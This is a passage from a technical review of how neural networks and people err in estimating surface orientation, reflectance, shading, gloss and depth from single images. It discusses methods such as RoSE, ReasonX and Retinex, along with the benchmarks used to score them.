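Han and colleagues traced one such preference to the training data. They trained two copies of their model on the same shapes, without reversed patches. In the first copy's training images, the light came from above and below equally often, while in the second's it came from above 80% of the time. They then showed both copies a picture that looks sunken if the light comes from above. Over 50 attempts, the first copy gave a balanced mix of raised and sunken shapes, and the second gave sunken ones more often. This is direct evidence that training data can create a light-from-above preference, although there was only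 one test picture. It also shows that ambiguity and training data can cause an error together, since the image is consistent with two shapes and the data influence which one the network returns.

Shading is more complicated in real scenes than in the training images. *Qualitative shape from shading* notes that programs that assume the same light everywhere, when tested on more realistic shading, often find ridges and valleys that do not exist. The patch model allows the light to vary somewhat but does poorly where a cast shadow covers a large area, such as the shoulder of a statue.

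### Predicting the shading first

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Normal Estimation via Shading Sequence Estimation*, attribute some errors to the output format. A normal map represents surface direction as colour, so small differences in direction appear as faint differences in colour. They argue that a network can therefore produce a map that looks right overall but yields a surface that is too smooth or has the wrong details.

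Their method, RoSE, first predicts how the object would look if it were uniformly matte and lit by nine lamps in turn. The lamps form a ring around the line of sight, at 45 degrees to it. A video generator produces the nine grey pictures as a short film, in which the value at each pixel should be

s_i = max(0, n · l_i)

for lamp direction l_i. The normal then follows by calculation. Take just two lamps, one to the right and one to the left, and the normal (0.6, 0, −0.8). The right lamp gives a brightness of 0.99 and the left lamp 0.14. Dividing their difference by 1.41 gives the sideways component, 0.6, and dividing their sum by 1.41 gives the component towards the camera, 0.8. A lamp above and one below would give the vertical component in the same way. With nine lamps, RoSE uses least squares:

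n = (LᵀL)⁻¹Lᵀs

The rows of L are the lamp directions, and s lists the brightness values. RoSE leaves out lamps whose light does not reach the point, because a brightness of zero doesn't show how far the surface is turned away from the lamp.

The main test used LUCES, a set of real photographs of 14 objects lit by nearby lamps. Lotus-G is an earlier network that predicts surface normals directly. For the version with a shading loss, the training program calculated shading from the predicted normals and penalised any difference from the true shading.

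| Method | Average angular error on LUCES |
|---|---|
| Video generator that outputs normals directly | 20.6° |
| Lotus-G, as published | 17.4° |
| Lotus-G, retrained on RoSE's data | 17.4° |
| Lotus-G, retrained with a shading loss | 16.2° |
| RoSE, colour input | 15.3° |
| RoSE, grey input | 14.5° |

Retraining Lotus-G on RoSE's data hardly helped, so the data alone cannot explain the improvement. The most informative comparison is between the two video generators, where changing the output from normals to shadings cut the error by about six degrees. This supports Li, Ma and colleagues' view that the output format matters. The three accounts of error don't cover this reduction, since changing the format adds neither information to the photograph nor scenes to the training data.

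Their explanation of why the format matters is less certain. The nine shadings contain the same information as the normals several times over, so independent mistakes can partly cancel. When the researchers added strong noise to one shading map, the normals changed by 5.2 degrees. Equally strong noise changed them by 20.7 degrees when added to all nine maps, and by 24.4 degrees when added to the normal map itself. Some of the benefit may therefore come from averaging rather than from greater sensitivity to fine detail.

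Near sharp edges, RoSE's error was 26.7 degrees, compared with 29.9 for Lotus-G and 26.8 for NiRNE, a direct estimator trained on nearly ten times as much data. If direct estimators mainly lose detail, RoSE should have a clear lead here too, but it barely beat NiRNE. More data may therefore achieve the same improvement at edges. RoSE also has trouble with transparent objects and large, dimly lit areas.

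### Seeing a surface and reporting it

A general-purpose model can judge a surface's orientation correctly but report it wrongly, for example by confusing left and right. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found this problem in models that answer in words, as described in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* They divided 100 rendered indoor images into small regions and repeatedly asked the models which of two regions faced more to the right, more upwards or more forwards. A program combined the answers into a ranking for each direction. The table gives the rank correlation between these rankings and the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and negative values mean the order tends to be reversed.

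| | Right | Up | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.17 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.41 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| Blank picture | −0.48 | −0.61 | 0.11 |
| Omnidata, a specialist network | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Correct answer to every question | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Even correct answers score well below 1, because each region gets a single rank.

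A model given a blank picture scored −0.61 for "up", so a strong negative score is not evidence of good perception with the sign reversed. A likely reason is that position predicts orientation in a room. The left wall faces right, and the ceiling faces down. A model gets both directions backwards if it predicts that regions on the left face left and regions at the top face up, as they would on the outside of a ball. The same happens if it treats "faces left" as "is on the left". Gemini 1.5 Pro's −0.57 may therefore have little to do with the photograph. GPT-4o's −0.14 is poor, but it is closer to the truth than the blank-picture result.

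Ramachandran and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step partly corrected the reversals. The prompt does not alter the image, so some of these errors must arise after the model has encoded it. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer reasoning models did better.

Image editors, which alter a picture according to written instructions, can draw a normal map instead of describing one. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, asked three of them for normal maps and depth maps of NYU's rooms without any further training. In a standard normal map, each colour channel is

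colour = (n + 1) / 2

If the third component points towards the camera, a surface facing the camera has the normal (0, 0, 1). The colour representing this normal is a pale violet-blue, made of half red, half green and full blue.

| Model | Average error of normals | Median error of normals | δ1 for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 17.7° | 11.1° | 59.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 20.5° | 13.9° | 75.6% |
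| LongCat-Image-Edit | 67.9° | 64.3° | 82.2% |

FireRed's average error matches the 17.8 degrees of Vision Banana, which was trained to draw normal maps. But Vision Banana's median error is lower, at 8.9 degrees, so it is more accurate on a typical pixel.

LongCat often drew a stylised picture instead of a standard normal map. Its depth maps of the same rooms were the best of the three, so a general failure to recover the rooms' geometry can't fully explain its error of 67.9 degrees. It might still be poor at estimating orientation, because a depth map can have accurate distances but inaccurate slopes. Calculating normals from its depth maps would help settle this, but only for large, smooth surfaces, because an ordinary grey image has only 256 levels. Over a range of 5 metres, each level covers about 2 centimetres, and a step of 1 millimetre was enough to turn a wall by 19 degrees.

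To correct for differences in convention, Liu and colleagues tried all 48 ways of ordering and reversing the three axes on five images, then used the best one for the whole test. This corrects a consistent swap of left and right, but not a picture in the wrong style. It could also hide a real error of perception. One of the 48 options reverses both left–right and up–down, which turns every bump into a dent. If an editor consistently misjudged rooms as inside out, the calibration would correct the error and the editor would score as accurate.

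### What polarised light adds

An ordinary photograph leaves out some of the information that light carries about orientation. Light reflected from a surface is usually polarised to some degree, which means that it vibrates more strongly in one direction than in others. Both the direction and the degree depend on how the surface is turned. A polarisation camera takes four pictures at once, through filters at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and software calculates

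s₀ = (I₀ + I₄₅ + I₉₀ + I₁₃₅) / 2, s₁ = I₀ − I₉₀, s₂ = I₄₅ − I₁₃₅

degree = √(s₁² + s₂²) / s₀, angle = ½ arctan(s₂ / s₁)

Readings of 60, 50, 40 and 50 give a degree of polarization of 20% and a polarization angle of 0°. An ordinary camera records only the total intensity, s₀.

Polarisation leaves some ambiguity about surface orientation. Turning a polarising filter by 180 degrees does not change the light it passes, so the angle of polarisation is the same for a surface tilted to the left and one tilted equally to the right. A single point could therefore belong to either a bump or a dent. Matte and mirror-like reflection also polarise light in different directions, so the angle is hard to interpret when the material is unknown.

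Li, Ono and colleagues trained the same network with and without polarisation data on 40,000 rendered scenes of scanned objects (*Revisiting Shape from Polarization in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, 2026). The table gives average errors over three sets of real photographs.

| Network | Input | Training examples | Average angular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their network | Colour and polarisation | 40,000 | 12.5° |
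| Their network | Colour only | 40,000 | 18.4° |
| Image generator retrained on the same scenes | Colour only | 40,000 | 14.7° |
| MoGe2 | Colour only | 8.9 million | 13.6° |

Polarisation cut the network's error by about a third, as the ambiguity account predicts. But the retrained image generator recovered most of that gain from colour alone, and MoGe2's error was within about a degree of the polarisation network's. On one of the three test sets, MoGe2 had the lower error, at 10.9 degrees against 12.8. For ordinary objects, broad training can evidently make up for much of the missing information. The comparison doesn't show whether it does so by improving the use of shading or the recognition of familiar shapes.

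Two of the polarisation network's failures help to separate these sources of information. It did no better than colour-only networks on a white, fuzzy baseball, which hardly polarises light. In pictures of whole scenes, it estimated the normals of individual objects well but got those of the walls and buildings behind them wrong. Li, Ono and colleagues attribute the second failure to training on objects alone, which gave the network no examples of how whole scenes are laid out.

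## Reflectance, shadow and illumination

To infer surface orientation from shading, a network has to distinguish changes in brightness caused by shading from those caused by reflectance. Researchers call this task intrinsic image decomposition. A system returns a reflectance map and a shading map, whose product should equal the photograph. The shading map usually covers everything the light contributes, including cast shadows and the light's colour.

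### Retinex and the hard-edged shadow

In 1971, Edwin Land and John McCann published Retinex, a rule that treats sharp changes in brightness as changes in surface reflectance and gradual ones as changes in illumination.

The method uses the logarithm of brightness, so the change from one pixel to the next is the change in paint plus the change in light. It assigns every change above a threshold to paint and the rest to light, then adds up each set separately.

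The table lists values at six points along a wall. They are base-2 logarithms relative to the first point, so −1 means half as much and −2 a quarter. The threshold is 0.5.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| Change from the previous point | – | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Paint according to Retinex | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
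| Light according to Retinex | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

If the paint on the right half of the wall is a quarter as reflective as the paint on the left, and the light fades evenly, Retinex is nearly correct. It estimates the reflectance ratio as 23% instead of 25% because it attributes the small change in light at the edge between the halves to the paint.

Now suppose that the whole wall has the same paint and a hard-edged shadow falls on its right half. If the shadow cuts the light to a quarter, the six brightness values are the same as before, so Retinex returns the same maps and assigns the shadowed half 23% of its true reflectance. No threshold gives correct results for both walls. Retinex makes the opposite error when paint changes gradually, treating the faded part of a curtain as dimly lit.

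Colour can help distinguish shadows from changes in reflectance. *Recovering Intrinsic Images from a Single Image* (Tappen, Freeman and Adelson, 2002) uses the fact that a change in the strength of white light multiplies red, green and blue by the same factor. If a surface has the colour (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) in full light and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in shadow, the two vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. A lower cosine indicates a change in reflectance.

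This rule also fails outdoors, where blue skylight lights the shadows. The same surface might have the colour (0.15, 0.12, 0.10) in shadow. The cosine drops to 0.975, and a program with a threshold of 0.99 would wrongly label the edge of the shadow as a paint edge.

### From edge rules to whole maps

For brightness changes without a change in colour, Tappen and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a classifier trained on images of shaded surfaces and ellipses and images of painted lines and ellipses. Where a small patch was ambiguous, the program used clearer evidence from elsewhere on the same contour. On a pillow with a painted smile, the middle of the mouth could have been a fold, but its corners were clearly paint, so the program labelled the whole mouth as paint.

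Tappen and colleagues' classifier left some shading around the sleeves in the reflectance map of a photographed sweatshirt. They suspected that the training images lacked such shapes, an early version of the data account, which attributes errors to the training data. All the training images were also lit from the right, and the classifier processed every new picture as if it were too.

Current networks estimate a value for every pixel without explicitly classifying edges. They learn mostly from rendered rooms, and many start from an image generator. Most generators build a picture from random noise, which can leave noise in the result. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, start from the photograph instead. In training, they mix an encoded photograph x₀ with its encoded reflectance map x₁:

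x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ + σ√(t(1 − t))·ε

Here ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. The noise disappears when t is 0 or 1. The network learns the direction from the mixture towards the reflectance map, and can then turn a new photograph into its map in as little as one step.

Other systems estimate only one of the two maps. The network in *FlowIID* (2026) estimates shading, then divides the photograph by it to get the reflectance.

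### How WHDR works

The usual score for reflectance in real photographs is the weighted human disagreement rate (WHDR). Bell, Bala and Snavely introduced it with their collection Intrinsic Images in the Wild. At least five people judged each pair of points and chose which had the darker surface, or answered that the two were equal. The score is

WHDR = total weight of the pairs on which network and people disagree ÷ total weight of all pairs

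The weight of a pair is the confidence in the human answer. A network's answer counts as "equal" unless one of its two reflectances exceeds the other by more than a threshold, usually 10%.

| Pair | Human answer | Weight | Network's reflectances | Ratio | Agrees at 10%? | Agrees at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wall in light, same wall in shadow | Equal | 1.0 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.33 | No | No |
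| White wall, sofa | Sofa darker | 0.9 | 0.80, 0.30 | 2.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Table, floor | Equal | 0.5 | 0.46, 0.40 | 1.15 | No | Yes |

The WHDR is 62.5% (1.5 / 2.4) at the 10% threshold and 41.7% at the 20% threshold. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition using Paradigms* (2020) notes that the threshold significantly affects published scores. Smoothing away the slow gradients in a finished reflectance map also improves the scores.

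Some errors have little or no effect on WHDR. Halving every reflectance leaves the ratios between points unchanged. The score is usually computed from the average of the three colour channels, so a map can show a white wall as pink without changing the score if the wall's average stays the same. A map can also lose the grain of a wooden table, because the points are scattered and few pairs compare one streak of grain with the next.

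The human answers can be wrong too. In *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes* (2025), researchers judged pairs of patches on a colour board and then compared the judgements with measurements. Eight of the 38 judgements were wrong, especially where a cast shadow darkened the board. This was one small test, but such errors would penalise a network for correctly discounting a shadow.

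### Measuring reflectance with a grey card

Wu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Measured Albedo in the Wild*, avoided human judgement by measuring reflectance. Their collection, MAW, has 888 photographs of 46 indoor scenes, with measurements of 434 surfaces. They photographed each surface with and without a grey card lying on it. The card and the surface receive the same light, so

surface reflectance = surface brightness × card reflectance ÷ card brightness

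If a card with a reflectance of 0.18 has a brightness of 0.09 and the surface has a brightness of 0.30, the reflectance of the surface is 0.60.

MAW's intensity score is the squared error in reflectance after fitting one multiplier to the whole image, so it ignores overall brightness, which a photograph leaves ambiguous. Its chromaticity score measures the difference in colour after matching the brightness of each surface separately, and a third score covers texture. The method needs a small flat patch and excludes very shiny surfaces, so it provides little information about errors on metal or mirrors.

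Wu and colleagues argue that researchers had overfitted their methods to WHDR. In one of their examples, the method with the better WHDR turned a wall pink and a chair red. When they fine-tuned three networks on MAW, the intensity, chromaticity and texture scores improved by 36%, 18% and 8% on average, even though WHDR worsened by 2%.

### Current results and ReasonX

Dirik, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonX*, improved two existing networks, Marigold and PRISM, using photographs without any measured reflectance. The method has four steps:

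1. Train a vision-language model on rendered images to compare two marked points, for example by answering whether they have the same surface colour or which receives more light.
2. Have the decomposition network produce eight versions of a map for a real photograph, using different random noise.
3. Ask the vision-language model about 40 pairs of points, and score each version by how often it agrees with the answers.
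4. Adjust the network to favour the versions that scored above the average of the eight.

There were 10,000 photographs. On rendered test images, the vision-language model correctly answered 89% of the questions about reflectance and 88% of those about light. The table compares both networks with RGB↔X and the later of two methods by Careaga and Aksoy, and lower numbers are better.

| System | WHDR at 10% | MAW intensity error (× 100) | MAW chromaticity error |
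|---|---|---|---|
| RGB↔X | 23.6% | 0.82 | 3.96 |
| Careaga and Aksoy | 16.8% | 0.54 | 3.37 |
| Marigold | 16.7% | 0.49 | 4.10 |
| Marigold with ReasonX | 15.2% | 0.41 | 4.01 |
| PRISM | 17.2% | 0.71 | 3.92 |
| PRISM with ReasonX | 12.9% | 0.43 | 3.78 |

ReasonX trains on comparisons between pairs of points, which WHDR also uses, so part of the improvement in WHDR could come from the training resembling the test. But PRISM's intensity error on MAW, which is based on measurements, also fell, by 39%. Colour improved by only 2% to 4%. Which system is best also depends on the score. Before ReasonX, Marigold and PRISM had nearly the same WHDR, although PRISM's intensity error was 45% higher.

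Corbi and colleagues reached a WHDR of 17.9% with their best model, which they trained only on rendered images. Giving the reflectance network an estimated shading map as an additional input lowered the WHDR from 24.4% to 18.4%, while giving it estimated surface normals raised the WHDR to more than 33%. One possible reason is that normals carry no information about cast shadows or the strength of the light.

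A more direct test is to photograph one scene under different lights, since the paint stays the same and the reflectance map should too. Dirik and colleagues used an existing collection of such photographs, some of them over- or underexposed. Marigold and PRISM produced noticeably different reflectance maps for the same scene under different lights, and ReasonX made the maps more consistent, especially near shadows and strong directional light. The evidence consists of example pictures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Consistency could be scored without measuring the true reflectance, by calculating how much each pixel in the map varies across the lights. This score would have to be combined with another, because a network that returned the same grey map for every photograph would be perfectly consistent.

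### Recurrent errors

Retinex wrongly leaves hard-edged shadows in the reflectance map, and networks leave both hard and soft ones. Corbi and colleagues report that the shading hint reduced this error for both soft shadows and light reflected between surfaces. Another network had estimated everything in the hint from the same photograph, so at least part of the error was avoidable and not due to ambiguity.

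The opposite error is to treat dark paint as shade. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one network's reflectance map lacked the pattern on a kitchen counter and a wooden shelf. If a system's reflectance and shading maps multiply to give the photograph, a pattern missing from the reflectance map must appear in the shading map, where it would represent stripes of shade on a plain surface.

Errors in colour are harder to classify. A white wall under an orange lamp gives the same pixels as an orange wall under a white lamp, so an orange reflectance map may be a wrong guess about an ambiguous picture. Corbi and colleagues found an orange or yellowish tint on faces and wood in the output of IntrinsicDiffusion, a network built on an image generator. Their own network also shifted some colours, and they suspect the cause is InteriorVerse, a collection of rendered images in which certain materials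 tend to have certain colours. A researcher could distinguish these causes by photographing the same room under lamps of several colours. A tint that changes with the lamp comes from light left in the map, while a constant tint suggests that the network has learned to associate certain materials with certain colours.

Highlights and reflections cause two different errors. Some networks copy the reflection in a mirror into the reflectance map, as if it were painted on the glass. Others predict nearly black reflectance for windows and the metal of a refrigerator.

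Whether the second error counts as one depends partly on how reflectance is defined. These maps record only matte reflectance, and bare metal has almost none, so a value near zero is defensible. But Corbi and colleagues point out that Hypersim, one of the main training datasets, gives near-zero values to both dark opaque objects and non-matte materials. A network trained on it can therefore learn to return the same value for black plastic and polished steel. Evaluators have to state their convention before counting errors, as they do for the depth of a window.

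### Whether the errors cancel

The ambiguity account predicts that errors in the reflectance and shading maps cancel. With logarithms to base 2, the two errors at a pixel are

e_R = log₂(estimated reflectance ÷ true reflectance)

e_S = log₂(estimated shading ÷ true shading)

The estimated reflectance and shading maps multiply to give the photograph only if their errors cancel, so that e_R + e_S = 0. Suppose a model estimates the reflectance of the earlier white sheet in dim light as 0.2 instead of 0.8, so that e_R = −2. The product then matches the photograph only if the model also estimates the shading as 1.0 instead of 0.25, so that e_S = +2.

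Systems such as *FlowIID* obtain reflectance by dividing the image by the estimated shading, so errors in the two maps cancel by design, as they do in Barron and Malik's program. A useful test therefore requires a network that estimates both maps directly.

Dirik and colleagues came close to such a test when they multiplied the estimated maps for each of 5,000 photographs and compared the products with the originals. The root-mean-square error was 0.184 for Marigold and 0.192 for PRISM, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. ReasonX reduced these errors only to 0.178 and 0.184. The product of the maps therefore often differs from the photograph, which suggests that many errors in the maps do not cancel.

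This error is only partial evidence against the ambiguity account. PRISM's product of reflectance and illumination leaves out highlights, so it would not reproduce a shiny object even if both maps were perfect. A wrong overall multiplier would also raise the error, even if the network had separated reflectance from illumination correctly. A low error would not have shown that mistakes cancel, because two correct maps also multiply to the photograph.

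Corbi and colleagues report a similar reconstruction error, but describe its calculation inconsistently. According to one table caption, they multiply the estimated reflectance by the estimated shading, but according to another, they multiply it by a shading map not marked as estimated. If they used the true shading, the reported error measures only the error in reflectance.

The decisive test between ambiguity and a shortcut is how e_R and e_S are related in scenes where both true maps exist, such as Hypersim's. A strong negative correlation would support ambiguity. A shortcut would be the better explanation if e_R were strongly negative inside cast shadows while e_S stayed near zero, because the network would have estimated the shadow correctly and still estimated the paint as too dark.

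### The checker-shadow display and image-restoring networks

In Edward Adelson's well-known display, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it have the same brightness in the picture, but people see the square in the shadow as much lighter. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, attribute this to how people interpret the shadow and the three-dimensional scene, and to their tendency to see a surface's lightness as constant when the lighting changes.

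In the checker-shadow illusion, the dark square might, for example, have a reflectance of 0.3 in full light and the light square 0.6 in half the light, so both have a brightness of 0.3. People misjudge the brightness of the pixels but correctly see which square has the lighter paint. A decomposition network should likewise assign the light square a higher reflectance. If it gave both squares the same reflectance, it would have left the shadow in its reflectance map.

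Researchers have mostly tested simpler displays on networks that do not estimate reflectance. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to remove noise, remove blur, or correct for the colour of the light, then showed them five classic illusions. In four, two equal greys look different because of their surroundings. In the fifth, bands of uniform brightness look uneven near their borders.

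In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) added deeper networks, networks trained to remove both noise and blur, and a published 17-layer denoising network. The table shows the number of grey illusions in which the output shifted in the same direction as human perception.

| Training task | 1 hidden layer (2018) | 2 hidden layers (2019) | 4 hidden layers (2019) | 17 layers (2019) |
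|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, weakly |
| Remove blur | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | – |
| Remove both | – | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Correct the light's colour | 3 of 5 | – | – | – |

The 17-layer network changed its input very little, so any illusion it produced would be small. The agreement with people is also easily lost. In the 2018 experiments, the noise-removing network stopped showing one of the grey illusions entirely when the test squares grew from 4 to 8 pixels.

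In another test, people adjusted the colour of a patch on a neutral background until it looked the same as a patch on a coloured one, and the researchers calculated the equivalent match for each network. People's matches shifted away from the surrounding colour, while those of the six smaller networks shifted towards it. A likely reason is that these networks average neighbouring pixels to remove noise, since Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a simple linear filter with a blurring component captured about 94% of the energy in one network's responses to natural images.

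Similar shifts in the grey displays may therefore have different causes in people and networks. The displays also contain no cast shadow, so the results do not show whether a network discounts shadows.

Newer work applies such tests to image generators. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, cites a 2025 paper by Gómez-Villa and colleagues that found human-like shifts in brightness inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. It also tests untrained networks, to separate the effect of training from that of the design. For brightness, however, it compares the networks' activations with a computer model of human vision, which is a less direct test than comparing them with people's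 answers.

### Gloss, image by image

Gloss provides a closer comparison, because researchers have collected human judgements and true values for the same images. Judging gloss requires distinguishing highlights from paint and estimating the strength of the surface's mirror-like reflection. Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021), in *Gloss perception*, rendered more than 70,000 scenes of mirror-like and nearly matte objects and trained many classifiers on them to find one that responded as people do.

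Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, rendered 36 shapes under 36 kinds of lighting from three random viewpoints, producing 3,888 images. They had 295 observers adjust the gloss of a reference object until it matched the object in each image. They then trained some networks on the true reflectance and others on the observers' settings.

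| | Correlation with true reflectance | Correlation with other people's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical observer | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 18-layer network trained on true reflectance | About 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
| Network with a single filter, trained on people's settings | – | 0.65 |

The observers agreed with each other far more than with the truth, so most of their errors were shared. The 18-layer network, trained on several hundred thousand additional images, became much more accurate than people and less like them. The single-filter network slides its filter over the image and keeps only the strongest response. The filter contains a bright blob on diagonal streaks, so the network roughly measures the most highlight-like spot in the image.

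Ambiguity alone cannot explain people's errors here, because the 18-layer network estimated reflectance well from the same kind of image. The images therefore contained most of the necessary information. People seem to use something like a shortcut, judging reflectance from a simpler cue such as how bright and sharp a highlight looks, even though lighting and shape also change the highlight. However, the network had an advantage because it learned from images with the same kind of simulated surface, while people brought assumptions from real objects.

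### Shadows in image generators

Marigold and PRISM build on image generators, and their success suggests that generators learn something about reflectance and illumination. But fine-tuning changes a generator's weights, so good maps from the fine-tuned model do not establish what the generator had already learned. A probe gives better evidence of this because it leaves the generator unchanged.

Shadows in generated images are another source of evidence. With a single lamp, a straight line from a point in a shadow through the point on the object that casts it must pass through the lamp's position in the image plane, which may lie outside the frame. If the lamp is at (0, 10) and a post has its tip at (2, 6) and the tip of its shadow at (4, 2), the line through the two tips passes through the lamp. If a second post has its tip at (1, 5) and the tip of its shadow at (0, 0), the line misses the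 lamp, so the second shadow cannot come from that lamp. Fukiage cites Farid (2022) and Sarkar and colleagues (2024) for the observation that generators frequently violate such physical and geometric constraints.

People often overlook these violations too. To compare people with image and video generators, Fukiage tested 25 generators without any further training. He rendered 96 scenes for each of three changes: mirroring the floor so that the shadows no longer matched the objects, doing the same with reflections, and mirroring the central object so that its shading no longer matched the light. About 26 people rated how natural each picture looked. For the generators, he added noise to each picture and measured how badly each generator predicted the noise. A larger error for the altered picture than for the original means the altered picture fits the generator's training less well.

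Across the 288 picture pairs, the median correlation between generators and people was 0.33, and the highest was 0.64. Generators and people both reacted strongly when a teapot's shadow pointed the wrong way, but hardly at all when the object had no distinctive parts such as a spout. This supports the view that generators learn which shadows usually go with which shapes rather than the geometric rule, under which the two objects' shadows are equally wrong.

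People objected strongly to a reflection with a slightly wrong hue, but it barely changed the generators' prediction error. Removing a cast shadow made the scene physically unnatural, yet it could even lower a generator's prediction error, presumably because a plain floor is easier to predict. Misplaced reflections raised prediction error more in larger generators, but the larger generators' errors did not match people's ratings any better.

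## Whether models and people make the same errors

In the gloss experiment, the network trained on true reflectance became more accurate than people and less like them. Even equal accuracy would not imply the same errors, because a person and a network that each put 80% of object pairs in the right depth order may fail on the same pairs or on entirely different ones. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* cites an experiment in which people and networks ordered depths about equally well, but people were much better at judging whether one object had a clear view of another.

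To tell whether models and people make the same errors, researchers have to compare them one image at a time. This can also help identify what causes the errors, because people should share those that come from ambiguity in the image but have no particular reason to share those that come from a network's training.

### Holding true depth constant

Correlating a network's depth estimates with people's is not enough. Both roughly follow the true depth, so they correlate strongly even if their errors have nothing in common. Partial correlation removes this effect. A researcher fits a straight line that predicts people's estimates from the true depth, and records how far each estimate lies above or below the line. The researcher does the same for the network, then correlates the two sets of leftovers. The formula gives the same result directly:

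partial correlation = (r_HM − r_HT × r_MT) / √((1 − r_HT²)(1 − r_MT²))

Here r_HM is the ordinary correlation between human and model estimates, and r_HT and r_MT are their correlations with the true depth.

The table gives invented distances, in metres, for four points in one picture.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Correlation with people | Partial correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
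| True depth | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | – | – |
| People | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | – | – |
| Network A | 2.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Network B | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.91 | −0.81 |

Networks A and B are equally accurate, because at every point their errors have the same size and opposite signs. Both have high ordinary correlations with people. Only the partial correlation shows that A tends to err in the same direction as people and B in the opposite direction.

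The method ignores the size of errors, so a network whose errors follow the human pattern at a tenth of the size still scores 1. It also removes only a linear relation to true depth. If people and a network both underestimate long distances nonlinearly, the nonlinear part of that error remains in the residuals and counts as agreement.

### Human errors in judging rooms

In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked 898 people online to judge distances in NYU's 654 indoor test photographs. Each photograph had eight marked points, and participants estimated each point's distance from the camera in metres, four points at a time. The analysis included 742 of the participants.

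People's errors had much in common. When Kubota and Fukiage split the participants at random and averaged each half, the two averages had a partial correlation of 0.81. The partial correlation between individual participants was 0.51, so each person also made errors that others did not share.

One shared error is depth compression, which earlier studies had also found. The best-fitting curve was

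estimate = 2.37 × (true depth)^0.543 − 0.81

According to this curve, people judge a point 1 metre away to be at 1.6 metres, a point at 4 metres to be at 4.2, and a point at 8 metres to be at only 6.5.

The other main error is a slant in judged depth. When two points were at the same true depth, people judged the one at the bottom of the picture to be about 4 metres nearer, on average, than the one at the top. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* mentions a related finding from OASIS, a collection of human judgements of surfaces, in which annotators usually got a surface's shape right but often misjudged its overall orientation.

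To separate these errors, Kubota and Fukiage fitted a formula to each picture:

estimate = a_z × (true depth)^γ + a_x × x + a_y × y + b

The exponent γ describes the compression and is the same for all pictures. The other terms stretch the scene, slant it sideways and vertically, and shift it. Without the exponent and the shift, the formula is the bas-relief transformation, with a_z, a_x and a_y corresponding to λ, μ and ν. A version without the exponent explained 98.5% of the variation in people's estimates, compared with 47% for the compression curve alone. The 98.5% overstates how well the formula describes those estimates, because four numbers are fitted to only eight points. Kubota and Fukiage warn of overfitting.

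The formula also explains most mistakes about which point is nearer. People got the order wrong in 25.4% of pairs, but their order differed from the formula's prediction in only 3.5%. They evidently saw the layout of a room fairly well, but stretched and tilted.

Kubota and Fukiage then applied the same analysis to 31 networks that output metres.

| Error | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of long distances | Strong | Present in most, but weaker |
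| Bottom of the picture judged too near | By about 4 metres | Slight in most, reversed in some trained on KITTI |
| Sideways slant | None on average, but people agreed on its direction in each picture | None on average in most, with a modest correlation with people's slant in each picture |
| Depth order that the fitted formula does not explain | 3.5% of pairs | More than 3.5% in all 31 |

Ambiguity alone does not easily explain the vertical slant. The networks received the same photographs and mostly avoided the slant, so the photographs contain enough information for a system with suitable assumptions to avoid it. However, many of the networks had trained on NYU and may have learned how its camera was usually held, which people had to guess.

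Uncertainty more easily explains the compression of distances. An observer who is unsure of a distance, and knows that most things in a room are fairly near, does best to guess somewhat short. But Kubota and Fukiage point out that training can also produce compression. For example, a network trained on inverse depth is penalized little for errors at long range, where inverse depth hardly changes. People and networks may therefore compress distances for different reasons.

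### A benchmark of 69 networks

In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) collected new judgements at 16 points in each of 652 street scenes from KITTI and 654 rooms from NYU. They excluded people whose answers correlated poorly with the group's, which left 1,547 participants for the streets and 1,483 for the rooms, or about 18 answers per point.

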